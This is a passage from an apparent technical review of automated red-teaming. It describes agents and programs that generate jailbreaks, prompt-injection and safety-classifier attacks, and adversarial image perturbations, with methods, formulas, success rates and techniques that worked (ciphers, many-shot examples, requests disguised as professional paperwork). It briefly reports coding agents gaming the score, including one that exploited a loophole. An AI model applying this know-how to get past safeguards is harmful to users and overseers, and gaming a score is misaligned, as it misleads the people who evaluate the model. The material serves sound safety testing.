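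Strategy libraries let the generator name its own categories. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a strategy as any text that raises the judge's score when added to a prompt. The program compares a weaker attempt with a stronger one and has a language model name and describe the difference. It files the description under the response that the weaker attempt received. When a target later gives a similar response, the program passes that description to the attacker model. Starting with no strategies, it collected 56 with one attacker model and 73 with another. It succeeded on an average of 57.7% of HarmBench's requests across eight targets, compared with 33.1% for Rainbow Teaming and 22.8% for PAIR. It had practised on the same requests, but success fell by less than 4% on new ones. Its success rate against Claude 2.1 was only 1.6%.

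The learning phase takes up to 150 attempts per request and several passes through the whole set. A tester can shorten it by starting from a seed library of known attacks. Adding seven published strategies raised AutoDAN-Turbo's success on GPT-4 Turbo from 88.5% to 93.4%. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) keeps a toolbox that accepts outside attacks of any kind, including optimisation algorithms, and records which combinations work. It can also write its own test cases from a broad category of risk, so the tester doesn't have to supply a list of harmful requests.

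Newer methods mostly use several cooperating agents or many-turn conversations. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 37 attack methods and tested 20 models that were recent in January 2026. In its tests, fixed templates were becoming less effective against the best models, while two multi-agent methods, EvoSynth and X-Teaming, could succeed more than 90% of the time even against advanced ones. No single method reliably shows how vulnerable a model is. Against Grok 4.1 Fast, the multi-turn method RedQueen succeeded 1.5% of the time and X-Teaming succeeded 90.5% of the time.

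### Editing the whole attack program

In all the systems above except the newest, people wrote the code that picks strategies, turns them into prompts and chooses targets, and that code stayed the same throughout the search. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) lets a coding agent change that code. Its three authors, who work at Microsoft, adapted the method from autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's project in which an agent improves a machine-learning program by trial and error.

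AutoRISE keeps the entire attack in one file, which starts with nine well-known techniques. In each round, the agent (Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6) reads the previous round's results, including which techniques failed and why the three judge models rejected them. It writes down a guess about the cause and edits the file. A separate program, which the agent is not allowed to change, then runs the attack for five minutes and has the judges vote on every response. (Gautam and colleagues checked the judges against human labels beforehand.) If the score has gone up, the edit stays; otherwise the agent restores the old file. Either way, it records the outcome in a notebook that it reads before the next edit.

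The score for a round is

$$S = 0.60\,r + 0.10\,d + 0.10\,n + 0.10\,c + 0.10\,t$$

where *r* is the share of attempts that succeed, *d* measures how much the round's prompts differ from one another, and *n* is the share of prompts unlike those of the previous three rounds. The last two terms measure coverage: *c* is the share of harm categories with at least three successes, and *t* is the share of target models with at least one.

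Gautam and colleagues tested whether the freedom to edit code matters by running three versions of the agent for 30 rounds each against GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The versions started from the same file and differed only in what they could edit. "Late rounds" are rounds 18 to 30, and success rates are shares of attempts.

| What the agent could edit | Success in round 1 (%) | Mean success in late rounds (%) | Best round (%) | Mean score in late rounds |
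|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings only | 17 | 46 | 55 | 0.56 |
| Settings, plus strategies described in words | 30 | 64 | 83 | 0.62 |
| The whole program | 21 | 79 | 85 | 0.72 |

The settings-only agent shifted attempts towards the two techniques that worked best, shortened the prompts and raised the number of attempts per round. It produced no new ideas after round 17 and left the file unchanged for the remaining 13 rounds.

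The second agent added seven strategies, but its largest gain came from rewriting the prompt-writing model's general instructions to describe GPT-4.1's weaknesses. Each new strategy helped only briefly, making the prompts look new for a round or two before they started to resemble the old ones again.

The third agent wrote eight functions that assemble prompts from interchangeable parts, including one that joins the opening of one type of prompt to the body of another. It also made the program choose techniques according to the category of harm. Its underlying ideas were much like the second agent's, as both ended up disguising requests as professional paperwork, such as peer reviews and legal testimony. Writing code let the third agent produce many more variations on the disguise and use each one for the categories where it worked.

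### How much of the gap comes from the search space

Gautam and colleagues conclude that the wider search space caused the gain. I accept this explanation for the 33-point gap between settings and the whole program, at least on this target. I am much less certain about the 15-point gap between described strategies and the whole program.

The experiment used one target and ran each version once. In round 1, the same starting file produced success rates of 17%, 21% and 30%, which gives some idea of the noise. Averaging over 13 rounds removes most of this kind of noise, but not the luck of finding a good idea early, because each round builds on the ones before. Only repeated runs could show how much that luck matters.

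The whole-program agent also had a head start. In round 2 it used knowledge from earlier AutoRISE runs to add five ready-made prompt functions and a scheme for choosing between them, and its success rate jumped from 21% to 50%. The settings-only agent could use such knowledge too, but could express it only as numbers. The experiment therefore didn't measure discovery from scratch. Still, the head start doesn't fully explain the whole-program agent's results, because the eight functions behind the late results came after this jump.

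Another possible explanation is the score, which gives 40% of its weight to variety and coverage. Subtracting the part due to success from the late averages leaves about 0.25 for the whole program, 0.24 for described strategies and 0.28 for settings only, out of a possible 0.40. The whole-program agent's lead in the score therefore came from success rather than variety and coverage. But the reward for variety may still have held the second agent back. In rounds 11 to 13, before the late period begins, it succeeded 67% to 75% of the time. An agent rewarded only for success could have stopped there, but this one kept looking for prompts that would count as new, and it finished at 60%. The whole-program agent succeeded about 78% of the time in rounds 13 and 14, which is only 3 to 11 points above the second agent's rate in rounds 11 to 13. The two agents' best single rounds were closer still,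 at 83% and 85%.

The settings-only agent also made more attempts, about 96 per round in its final configuration. The whole-program agent shortened its rounds because its success rate dropped beyond about 50 attempts. A 79% success rate over 50 attempts gives about 40 successes, while a 46% rate over 96 attempts gives about 44. A tester who wants the most working prompts per round might therefore do just as well by tuning only the settings, though all the prompts would come from the original nine techniques.

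The experiment supports the narrower claim that, when a high score requires both success and variety, an agent that can write code keeps its success rate up for longer than one that can only add descriptions.

### Stronger targets, held-out models and cost

Better evidence for the wide search space comes from two longer runs in which the agent could edit everything. The Standard run lasted 36 rounds and attacked four moderately resistant models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 3. About 90% of its successes came from three of the nine starting techniques, so the agent got little use from its freedom to invent attacks. The Frontier run lasted 150 rounds and attacked GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, which have stronger safety training. The starting techniques stalled at a success rate of 1% to 2%. In round 101 the agent began to encode requests with a cipher generated in code, and about 20 rounds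 later it began to put many harmless examples before the request. It then wrote a rule to send each type of attack to the model that was vulnerable to it. The cipher and the added examples produced 97% of the run's successes.

Liu and colleagues had already listed both ideas, ciphers and very long contexts, among the strategies that people had devised by 2024. But a program that can only reweight its starting techniques would not have found them on its own, and the routing rule has to be written as code. For testers, this suggests starting with a narrow search and widening it when the success rate stalls. It also suggests running the search for a long time, because anyone who had stopped the Frontier run after 100 rounds would have reported that the two models were nearly safe from this attacker.

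Gautam and colleagues then took 200 successful prompts from each run and sent them unchanged to 11 models. Five of these were held out, meaning the agent had not attacked them during development.

| Held-out model | Standard prompts (%) | Frontier prompts (%) | JBDistill-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0 | 43.5 | 37.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.0 | 41.5 | 41.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 23.0 | 40.5 | 24.6 |
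| Grok 4 | 21.0 | 44.5 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0 | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| Mean | 40.0 | 35.7 | 23.0 |

JBDistill-Bench, a selection of existing attacks, had the highest mean of the eight older prompt sets in the comparison. The headline result is that the Standard prompts beat it by 17.0 points, but half of that lead comes from GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of a model that the agent had practised on. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the mean is 33.8% for the Frontier prompts, 28.0% for the Standard prompts and 19.5% for JBDistill-Bench. The Frontier set is therefore the better choice for an unfamiliar model, even though its overall mean is lower than the Standard set's. Gautam and colleagues also report gains of up to 16 points on frontier models, but these gains are on the two models that the Frontier run was developed against. On GPT-5.2, the only held-out model in their frontier group, the Frontier set reached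 8.5% and the best of the older sets 1.4%.

The comparison doesn't settle whether editing programs beats a strategy library. A version of AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 13.6% on the held-out models, but Gautam and colleagues gave it 2 rounds per prompt instead of the 150 its designers used, which would have cost too much. Several of the other older sets consist largely of undisguised harmful requests, which most current models refuse.

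The two long runs took 15.4 hours and cost $116 in model fees. The Standard run cost $41 and produced 579 successful prompts, at $0.07 each. The Frontier run cost $75 and produced 258, at $0.29 each. These totals leave out the cost of the coding agent and use GPT-4o's prices for two models that had no public price, so the real bill was higher. It would probably still be small compared with the wages of a human team. The three judges accounted for 54% of the listed cost in the first run and 72% in the second. Testers who can check success with ordinary code, such as a check for whether an agent sent the forbidden email, would avoid most of that expense.

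## Running a search over attack programs

A coding agent that rewrites attack programs has to learn from each trial, and its access to the target determines how much it can learn. With white-box access, each trial returns a number that shows how close the attack came, even if it failed. With black-box access, the agent gets only the target's answers and a judge's verdict on them. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026), published in March and later revised, ran a white-box search. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran a black-box search in October.

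### The token-forcing loss

Claudini's agent works on attacks of the same type as GCG. Such an attack adds a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to the prompt. It looks for the suffix that makes the model produce a chosen output, the target sequence. The token-forcing loss measures how close it has come. For a suffix *x* and a target sequence *t*₁ to *t*ₜ of length *T*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p\,(t_i \mid x,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

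where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the next target token after reading the prompt, the suffix and the target tokens so far. If the model is certain to produce the target, every probability is 1 and the loss is 0. For a target of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. The published pseudocode averages over the tokens, so a reported loss of 0.26 corresponds to a typical probability of about 77% per token, and a loss of 2.45 to about 9%.

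In a real jailbreak, the target is usually the opening of a compliant answer. Nine of the 33 older methods that the agent could read contain parts made for jailbreaks, such as penalties for refusals. On realistic targets, a lower loss might come from a trick that suits such answers rather than from a better search. For their main run, Panfilov and colleagues used targets of ten tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, and gave the model no prompt except the suffix. A random sequence has no meaning or pattern to exploit, so only a good optimiser (the program that searches for suffixes) should be able to lower the loss.

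They also removed most of the jailbreak-specific parts from the older methods, so a method that ranks low in this contest may still be good at the job it was built for. A 15-token suffix still has room for the ten target tokens themselves. One agent found this loophole, and the team left its program out of the main comparison.

### Claudini's loop

The agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, starts with the code of the 33 methods, which date from 2019 to 2026, and the loss that each achieved. It then repeats four steps:

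1. It reads the methods and results so far.
2. It proposes a new optimiser and writes it in Python.
3. It sends the program to a computing cluster, which runs it on a set of training targets within a fixed budget.
4. It studies the resulting loss and begins again, with the new program added to the library.

People can step in if the agent gets stuck or starts gaming the score, as it did late in one run. At the end, the team tests the programs on target sequences the agent never saw.

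The budget is a number of arithmetic operations, not steps or hours. Panfilov and colleagues count two operations per parameter and token for running the model, and four more for computing a gradient. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 25 tokens of suffix and target, one run takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations and one gradient another 7 × 10¹¹. At each step, GCG normally computes one gradient and tries 512 candidate suffixes, so a budget of 10¹⁷ operations allows about 555 steps. With 64 candidates per step, it could take about 4,260. Every optimiser has to trade work per step against the number of steps, so none can win merely by doing more work per step.

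The main run had 100 experiments on three open-weight models: 19 on Qwen-2.5-7B, 44 on Llama-2-7B and 37 on Gemma-7B. The team switched models whenever progress stalled, to encourage improvements that carry over to other models. Each agent used five graphics cards and an ordinary subscription, which cost $200 for Claude Code.

### Comparison with tuned older methods

Older attacks often do badly because nobody has tuned their settings, so Panfilov and colleagues tuned 25 of them with Optuna, a standard program that uses the results of past trials to choose the next settings. Each method got 100 trials on Qwen-2.5-7B. The best of these 2,500 trials reached a training loss of 1.41. The agent had beaten that by its sixth experiment, and its 82nd program reached 0.12. As tuning continued, Optuna's training loss kept falling while its loss on other targets stopped improving, a sign of overfitting.

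The table shows the mean loss on held-out targets for that 82nd program. I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, had the best average of the tuned methods. The last column gives the lowest loss that any older method, tuned or not, reached on each model. The agent had never worked on the last two models.

| Model | Agent's program | Tuned I-GCG | Best older method for that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.27 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
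| Llama-2-7B | 4.49 | 3.16 | 3.05 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.33 | 3.27 | 2.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.41 | 1.86 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Mean | 1.85 | 2.51 | 2.00 |

On average, the agent's program clearly beat the best single older method. On Llama-2-7B, it did worse than that method, even though the agent ran more experiments on that model than on any other. It also did worse there than untuned GCG, which had a loss of 4.15. On Gemma-2-2B, an older method with its default settings beat every program the agent wrote.

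If a tester picks the best older method for each model, instead of using one for all of them, the mean falls to 2.00, close to the agent's 1.85. The tester can only make that choice after running dozens of methods, so the agent's program is still more practical. But a tester who already has a large, well-tuned library may gain much less from a new program than in the headline comparison.

### Four agents

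Panfilov and colleagues repeated the search on Qwen-2.5-7B with three other agents: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6.

| Source of the optimiser | Loss on training targets | Loss on held-out targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| I-GCG variant, tuned by Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
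| I-GCG variant, default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |

Claude and Kimi were about equally good. GPT-5.5 only slightly beat the tuned baseline on held-out targets, and GLM-5.1 did worse than tuning alone. A poor result from one agent is therefore weak evidence that no better attack exists, especially since newer models have already replaced all four. Using several agents doesn't guarantee different attacks. Claude and Kimi separately found the same combination of two older methods, with different settings.

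### From random tokens to prompt injection

The team then tried the programs on a realistic task, attacking Meta-SecAlign-70B, the model trained to resist injections from the tests by Nasr and colleagues. Each of the 50 test cases contained a harmless instruction from the user and outside data with an injection. The attack succeeded if the model printed one fixed word instead of doing what the user had asked.

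The best programs from Claude and Kimi succeeded in all 50 cases, and the best one from GPT-5.5 in 92%. The best older method, after tuning, succeeded in 82%. Claude's and Kimi's programs lead that method by only nine cases, but luck is an unlikely explanation because there were no cases where the older method succeeded and they failed. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, Kimi's program succeeded in 92% of cases and Claude's in 84%. The larger model was easier to break even though the budgets were nearly equal relative to model size. Panfilov and colleagues also attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a safety classifier from OpenAI. The best programs from two separate runs succeeded on 75% and 80% of held-out requests, compared with 48% for the best older method.

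Nasr and colleagues had already broken Meta-SecAlign with a black-box search. The new finding is that the agent developed its programs without seeing Meta-SecAlign or a prompt injection. The finished program still uses the target's gradients to fit each suffix, but nobody had to design a new program for this defence.

The 100% result is less alarming than it looks, for two reasons. The test required the attack to make the model print a fixed word, which is easier than making an agent carry out a harmful action. The programs also choose tokens directly, and some of the resulting sequences would turn into different tokens if somebody typed them as text, so an attacker who can only send text might not be able to deliver them.

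Panfilov and colleagues argue that nobody should believe a new defence's robustness claims until it has withstood an autoresearch attack. Their results suggest that testers who have a model's weights could first run the attack programs that the agents have already written, which is cheaper than running a new search. If one of those programs breaks the defence, the testers don't need a new search.

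### Searching without gradients

Most commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text, so none of these optimisers can attack them directly. The agent then has to work from successes and failures, which give it much less information than a loss. If a program fails on every goal, its success rate is zero however close it came to succeeding.

*Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced EvoSynth, which splits the work among four agents and starts without a library of known attacks. For each harmful request, one agent proposes an approach and another turns it into a program. When the program fails, the second agent reads the target's answer and the judge's verdict, rather than just the success rate, and rewrites the source code. EvoSynth stores the program once it runs properly and its score passes a fixed threshold.

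A third agent chooses a program from the store and uses it in a conversation with the target. The probability of choosing a program is proportional to exp(*Q*/β), where *Q* is a running average of the program's past rewards and a higher β makes the choice more random. If two programs have *Q* values of 0.8 and 0.4, the agent chooses the better one 88% of the time when β is 0.2 and 60% of the time when β is 1. After a failed conversation, the fourth agent decides whether the idea or the program caused the failure and sends the work back to the agent responsible. EvoSynth can query the target up to 180 times per request.

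Passing the threshold shows that a program works, but not that it improves on the programs already in the store. RedDarwin uses a relative test and starts from a large library.

### How RedDarwin revises, combines and invents

Ma and colleagues turned 47 published jailbreak methods into programs with a common interface. Each program takes a goal and a target model and returns the conversation and the final answer. The coding agent, which uses the model Kimi K3, can change any part of a program, including how it searches, how it reacts to a refusal and how many turns it takes. It produces candidates in three ways:

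- **Revision** keeps the central idea of one program and changes the parts that seem to have failed.
- **Combination** builds a single program out of parts from two parents.
- **Invention** has no assigned parent, though the agent can see the library and the record of earlier attempts.

The agent runs each candidate on 50 harmful goals against four development models, which makes 200 attempts. It reads the full conversations, including the failures, edits the program and runs it again. RedDarwin keeps the final version of a revision only if its mean success rate is higher than the original program's. On the same measure, a combination has to beat its parents, and an invention has to beat related programs in the library. Kept programs join the library and can become parents.

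Of 72 candidates, 65 passed. The rule requires no minimum improvement, so a single extra success in 200 attempts is enough. One combination passed by exactly that margin, with 92.0% against 91.5% for its stronger parent. The agent also edits its programs repeatedly against the same 50 goals, so some of the measured gains must be luck or overfitting.

Most gains were too large for that to be the main explanation. Revision improved 44 of the 47 methods and raised their mean success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%, and only four of the 44 gained less than five percentage points. Results for familiar methods varied widely. TAP rose from 32.5% to 91.5% and PAIR from 18.5% to 22.5%, while AutoDAN-Turbo fell from 13.5% to 2.5%.

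Success rates also differed widely between targets. On GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant of the four development models, the 47 revised programs averaged 13.4%, up from 5.3%. On the other three models, the average rose from about 23% to 59%. Only five revised programs succeeded on more than half the goals against GPT-5.6-Luna. Revising old attacks in bulk therefore worked well against the weaker targets, but a few programs produced nearly all the successes against GPT-5.6-Luna.

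### Choosing parents

A mediocre attack may contain a part that works very well inside another program. RedDarwin therefore judges potential parents by their offspring and ignores their own success rates. For each program *i*, it draws a random number θ from a Beta distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1:

$$\theta_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}\Big(1+\sum_{c} R(c),\;\; 1+\sum_{c}\big(1-R(c)\big)\Big)$$

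The sums run over the program's offspring *c*, and *R*(*c*) is the mean success rate of *c* on the development models. Programs with high draws become parents.

Suppose a program has three offspring with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The rates add up to 2.1 and the shortfalls from 1 add up to 0.9, so the program's distribution is Beta(3.1, 1.9), with a mean of 3.1 / (3.1 + 1.9) = 0.62. A program without offspring has the distribution Beta(1, 1), in which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Its draw will be higher than the first program's 38% of the time, so untried programs keep getting chances. As a program gains offspring, its distribution narrows and its draws vary less.

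One program was a parent of seven of the 15 combinations. Its revised version succeeded 75.5% of the time, while those seven offspring averaged 95.4%. This fits the idea that good parents need not be the best attacks. However, the rule gives both parents equal credit for each offspring, so a program can also rate well as a parent because its partners are strong. One of this program's partners had already scored 95.0% alone, and their offspring scored only two points more.

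The 15 combinations beat their stronger parent by an average of 10.7 points, though two did worse. One of these two fell 24 points short and failed the retention test, but it was later used as a parent twice, and one of its offspring succeeded on every goal against all four development models. A strict retention rule can discard useful parts, which is a good reason to keep the code and records of failed programs.

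### New goals and unseen models

After the search, Ma and colleagues froze the library and picked the programs with the best development scores: five originals, five revisions, three combinations and three inventions. They ran these on 50 new goals against the four development models and three unseen ones. Across all seven models, the evolved programs succeeded 76.3% of the time and the originals 38.5%. On the unseen models alone, the figures were 64.6% and 37.5%.

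Switching to unseen models hurt the evolved programs much more than switching to new goals. The programs averaged 91.8% during development and 85.0% on new goals with the same models, so they had not simply adapted to the 50 development goals. On unseen models the average fell to 64.6%, and the size of the drop varied with both the model and the type of program.

| Programs | Success in development (%) | GLM-5.3-Flash (%) | Gemini-3.8-Flash (%) | MiniMax M3 (%) |
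|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 50.2 | 26.8 | 46.0 | 39.6 |
| Revisions | 85.1 | 58.0 | 57.6 | 82.8 |
| Combinations | 97.7 | 72.7 | 47.3 | 94.7 |
| Inventions | 97.2 | 54.0 | 23.3 | 88.0 |

On Gemini-3.8-Flash, the 11 evolved programs averaged 45.5%, no better than the five originals. The inventions did about half as well as the originals, and one fell from 96.5% in development to 12% on this model. The best program on Gemini, at 84%, was a revision with the second-lowest development score of the 11. The averages are rough because each group has only three to five programs, but a tester who had kept only the program that scored highest in development would have badly underestimated how vulnerable Gemini was.

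Ma and colleagues kept the whole library and let a coding agent choose programs from it. The agent could adapt the programs as it went and had ten queries per goal. It succeeded on 80% of the goals against Gemini-3.8-Flash, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 100% against GPT-5.6-Sol. The GPT-5.6-Sol result may be partly due to the use of a related model, GPT-5.6-Luna, in development.

To see how much the library contributed, they ran the same agent on 20 goals against Gemini with different libraries. It succeeded on 25% of the goals with no library, 50% with the originals and 75% with the full library, though each step is a difference of only five goals. For another agent, based on Grok 4.6, the full library raised the success rate from 30% to 50%, so the benefit also depends on how well the agent can use the library.

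The search is fairly slow. On average, each candidate took 6.9 hours from start to finish, including pauses, and required 156 requests to the model that did the editing.

### Validation sets and refutable explanations

RedDarwin uses the same goals to improve its attack programs and to decide which ones to keep. *RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses separate goals for the two jobs. Its search space is also much smaller, because the agent's seven attack tools are fixed and only a short, readable document with advice on which tools to use and when evolves. The agent collects experience on training cases and proposes an edit to the document. RedEvoAgent accepts the edit only if the new version scores strictly higher than the current one on validation cases. A third set of cases is reserved for the final test.

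RedEvoAgent also credits each success to the tool that the agent used just before the successful query. If it simply counted how often each tool appeared in successful runs, it would recommend the agent's favourite tool still more strongly, even when another tool had made the difference. Crediting the last tool probably undervalues combinations, because that tool works on a prompt that earlier tools may already have changed. Zhang and colleagues partly make up for this by measuring each tool separately before the search begins.

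All of these loops mainly store what worked. If a stored attack later fails, the tester can't tell whether the developers have fixed the weakness or the attack doesn't suit the new case. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, July 2026) addresses this by storing explanations. Its targets are Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents, each running three different models.

An entry in the library states why an attack works, what condition it needs and what evidence would refute the explanation. For example, an entry might say that an agent makes a privileged change for someone who claims to own a file because the agent never checks the claim. If the record shows that the agent did check, that explanation is wrong. The searching agent has to write down its hypothesis before it designs the attack, so it can't invent a reason afterwards.

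An explanation enters the final library after at least three confirmations, at least one of them in a successful attack. It also has to satisfy

$$\frac{\text{confirmations}+1}{\text{conclusive tests}+2}\;\ge\;0.6$$

Three confirmations in four tests are enough, giving 4/6, or 0.67, but three in five are not, giving 4/7, or 0.57. The left side has the same form as the mean in RedDarwin's parent rule, and in both cases this form keeps a few lucky results from counting too much. Every ten rounds, a separate critic agent with no memory of the search looks for gaps, weak hypotheses and signs of score gaming.

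The final test allowed one attack per held-out case, with no retries. The explanations led to success in 47.0% of cases, compared with 32.8% for the best competing method, the attack program from AutoRISE. Mao and colleagues ran their own search on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but had the competing methods generate attacks with Qwen-3.7-Max, so part of the gap may come from the difference in models. The critic seems to matter a great deal for success on held-out cases, which fell by about 18 points without it. Success during the search hardly changed, from 74.0% to 72.5%.

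Mao and colleagues also replayed the attacks that came with the three benchmarks, which required no search. These attacks succeeded in 37.0% of cases on average, more than any of the competing search methods. On one benchmark, DTap, they did slightly better than the stored explanations (42.9% against 42.2%).

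## Generating attacks on image classifiers and other systems that are not chatbots

A language model can write a jailbreak directly, but the thousands of tiny colour changes that fool an image classifier are impractical to write out. It has to write a program that computes the changes, an instruction that a second network converts into changes, or a description for an image generator. Checking the result is often easier than with a chatbot, because a tester can compare the classifier's answer with the correct label and doesn't need a judge.

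### Breaking published defences with code

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether coding agents could break published image defences by themselves. The team searched 612,495 papers, found 211 varied defences with public code, and tried to run them. Most didn't work after a few hours of effort, usually because they needed outdated software or came without instructions. That left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, the team added 24 exercise defences from a Google self-study course, which are published defences rewritten to be as simple as possible.

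For each defence, the agent can have the paper, the source code, a working function that runs the defended classifier, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change each image. It has to return altered versions of the images that stay within the limit, which is 8/255 for photographs. The rules don't restrict its method, time or computing power. A defence counts as broken if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its normal accuracy, so a classifier that normally gets 90% right has to fall below 45%.

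Asking a model for a finished attack broke nothing, even with eight tries. Letting it run and debug its code for 30 rounds broke three defences at most. The team then split the work into the four steps that a human attacker would take. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, completed them for the following numbers of the 51 real defences:

1. Run the defence as a single function that takes an image and returns a probability for each label (31 defences).
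2. Rewrite that function so that it has a usable gradient (22).
3. Take one step along the gradient, to check that the direction is useful (13).
4. Take many small steps, which is the standard gradient attack (11).

Of the 40 failures, 20 came at the first step and nine at the second. In those 29 cases the agent never had a gradient to attack with, so its failure is almost no evidence about the defence. A tester who uses a coding agent should therefore record how far each attempt got, and not count a crashed program as a sign of robustness.

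Research code caused much of this trouble. Many defences alter the image with long stretches of ordinary Python, which the agent struggled to convert into operations that have gradients. In one case it invented a gradient that summed the pixels. Old software caused even more trouble. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

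In July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published a conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* with results for newer models. The table combines results from both versions.

| Attacker | Exercise defences broken (%) | Real defences broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Several agents together | 87 | 37 |

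(For Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attacks on real defences, the March text gives 6 of 51, or 13%, but a caption in the same paper gives 9, or 17%.)

Success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched Opus 4 on the exercises but broke fewer than half as many real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than 3.5 on the exercises but better on real code. A tester choosing an agent should try it on code similar to what it will have to attack.

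The two sets also contain different defences, so messy code isn't the only reason for the gap. The real set includes a few classifiers trained on adversarial images, a method that still holds up against adaptive attacks, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). One of these classifiers, TRADES, gets 85.4% of ordinary images right. The best agent reduced that only to 57.2%, and accuracy must fall below 42.7% for the defence to count as broken. Some of the unbroken defences may be so sturdy that even a perfect attacker could not score 100%.

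The results also include k-Winners-Take-All, which a hand-built attack had already broken. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the accuracy of the benchmark's version from 85.0% to 2.0%, though its training data could have included a description of the hand-built attack. Carlini and colleagues doubt that such training data helped much in general, since success rates hardly rose when they gave the agents the published attack papers.

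These scores are out of date. All the models in the table are from 2025 or earlier, and the project's public table of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best single agent broke 21% of the real defences in the March version and 30% in the July version. By March 2026, the agents in *Claudini* were writing attack programs that beat older ones that had been tuned, though the targets were language models. The 37% that several agents reached together therefore shouldn't reassure anyone defending an image classifier today.

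### Turning a sentence into a perturbation

*DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses a language model to turn a one-sentence description of an attack's aim into a pattern of noise to add to a picture. The aim might be, for example, to make a captioning model describe the picture as two stuffed bears on a bench.

A language model with about a billion parameters reads the instruction and replies with a short sentence containing one of four special markers. These stand for making a model see something specific, making it fail to recognise the image, making it fail to outline the objects, and causing both kinds of failure at once. The system takes the model's internal state at the marker, a list of numbers that encodes the request, and passes it through a small network to get an attack vector *E*. A generator then turns *E* and some random noise *Z* into the perturbation:

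$$\delta=G(E,Z),\qquad \max_j|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon$$

The second part caps the change to each colour value at ε. Each marker has its own generator *G*. The generator doesn't take the picture as input, so the same pattern can be added to any picture.

Sun and colleagues trained the system by attacking openly available models and relied on the patterns also working against other models. For an attack with a specific target, training moves the model's internal representation of the altered picture towards that of a picture matching the requested caption. For an attack meant to make recognition fail, training moves the representation away from that of the original picture. For an attack on outlining, training favours patterns that make the model mark everything as background, whichever object the user points to. The team trained the specific-target attack first because the others learned faster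 and dominated when all were trained together.

The tests covered classification, matching images with text, captioning and outlining objects. In the hardest test, the attack had to make commercial models describe a requested scene. The table shows success rates on 100 images for the version of the attack that uses a two-billion-parameter language model. Unlike M-Attack, AnyAttack also avoids running a separate optimisation for each image.

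| Target model | AnyAttack, best version (%) | DarkLLM (%) | M-Attack, best version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.0 | 64.6 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.0 | 58.6 | 63.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.0 | 63.6 | 77.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 46.0 | 60.6 | 69.0 |

These rates are less alarming than they sound, because weak matches counted as successes. A language model rated how similar the target's description of the altered picture was to its description of the requested scene, and any rating above 0.3 counted as a success. On its scale, 0.3 to 0.5 means the same general theme but a different description. DarkLLM's average rating on these models was only 0.23 to 0.28. The attack was also allowed changes of up to 16/255, twice the usual limit for classifiers. It often pushes a model towards the requested scene, but it doesn't reliably determine the caption.

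The outlining results are more impressive. The score is the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines, where 100 is perfect. On SAM-Huge, a large segmentation model from Meta, DarkLLM lowered the score from 53.6 to 21.5 when the user pointed at an object and from 74.5 to 46.9 when the user drew a box around it. The lowest scores from earlier attacks in the comparison were 47.2 and 71.2. Scores for the smaller SAM-Base are lower still, but Sun and colleagues trained DarkLLM on that model. On ordinary classification, DarkLLM removed an average of 76.5% of the accuracy of four models, the same as X-Transfer, an existing specialised attack. The only defences tested were changes of brightness and contrast, so the results are little evidence of how well DarkLLM would work against classifiers that somebody has seriously tried to protect.

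Letting users word instructions freely widens the choice of goals much more than the choice of perturbations. When the team replaced the target captions with longer ones written by another model, the success rate on the five commercial models stayed between 57% and 68%, so the system also works with descriptions it wasn't trained on. But this test changed only the caption and kept the usual wording for the rest of the instruction. Whatever the user writes, the system produces noise from one of four generators, within a fixed limit per colour value. Producing fog or wood grain, like the attacks in ImageNet-UA, would require building and training another generator.

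This is still useful, because a tester can try hundreds of goals against an image model without running a new optimisation for each. M-Attack is better for measuring how vulnerable a model is to attacks with one particular goal, because it had a higher success rate on all five models.

### Descriptions, poisoned training data and renamed symbols

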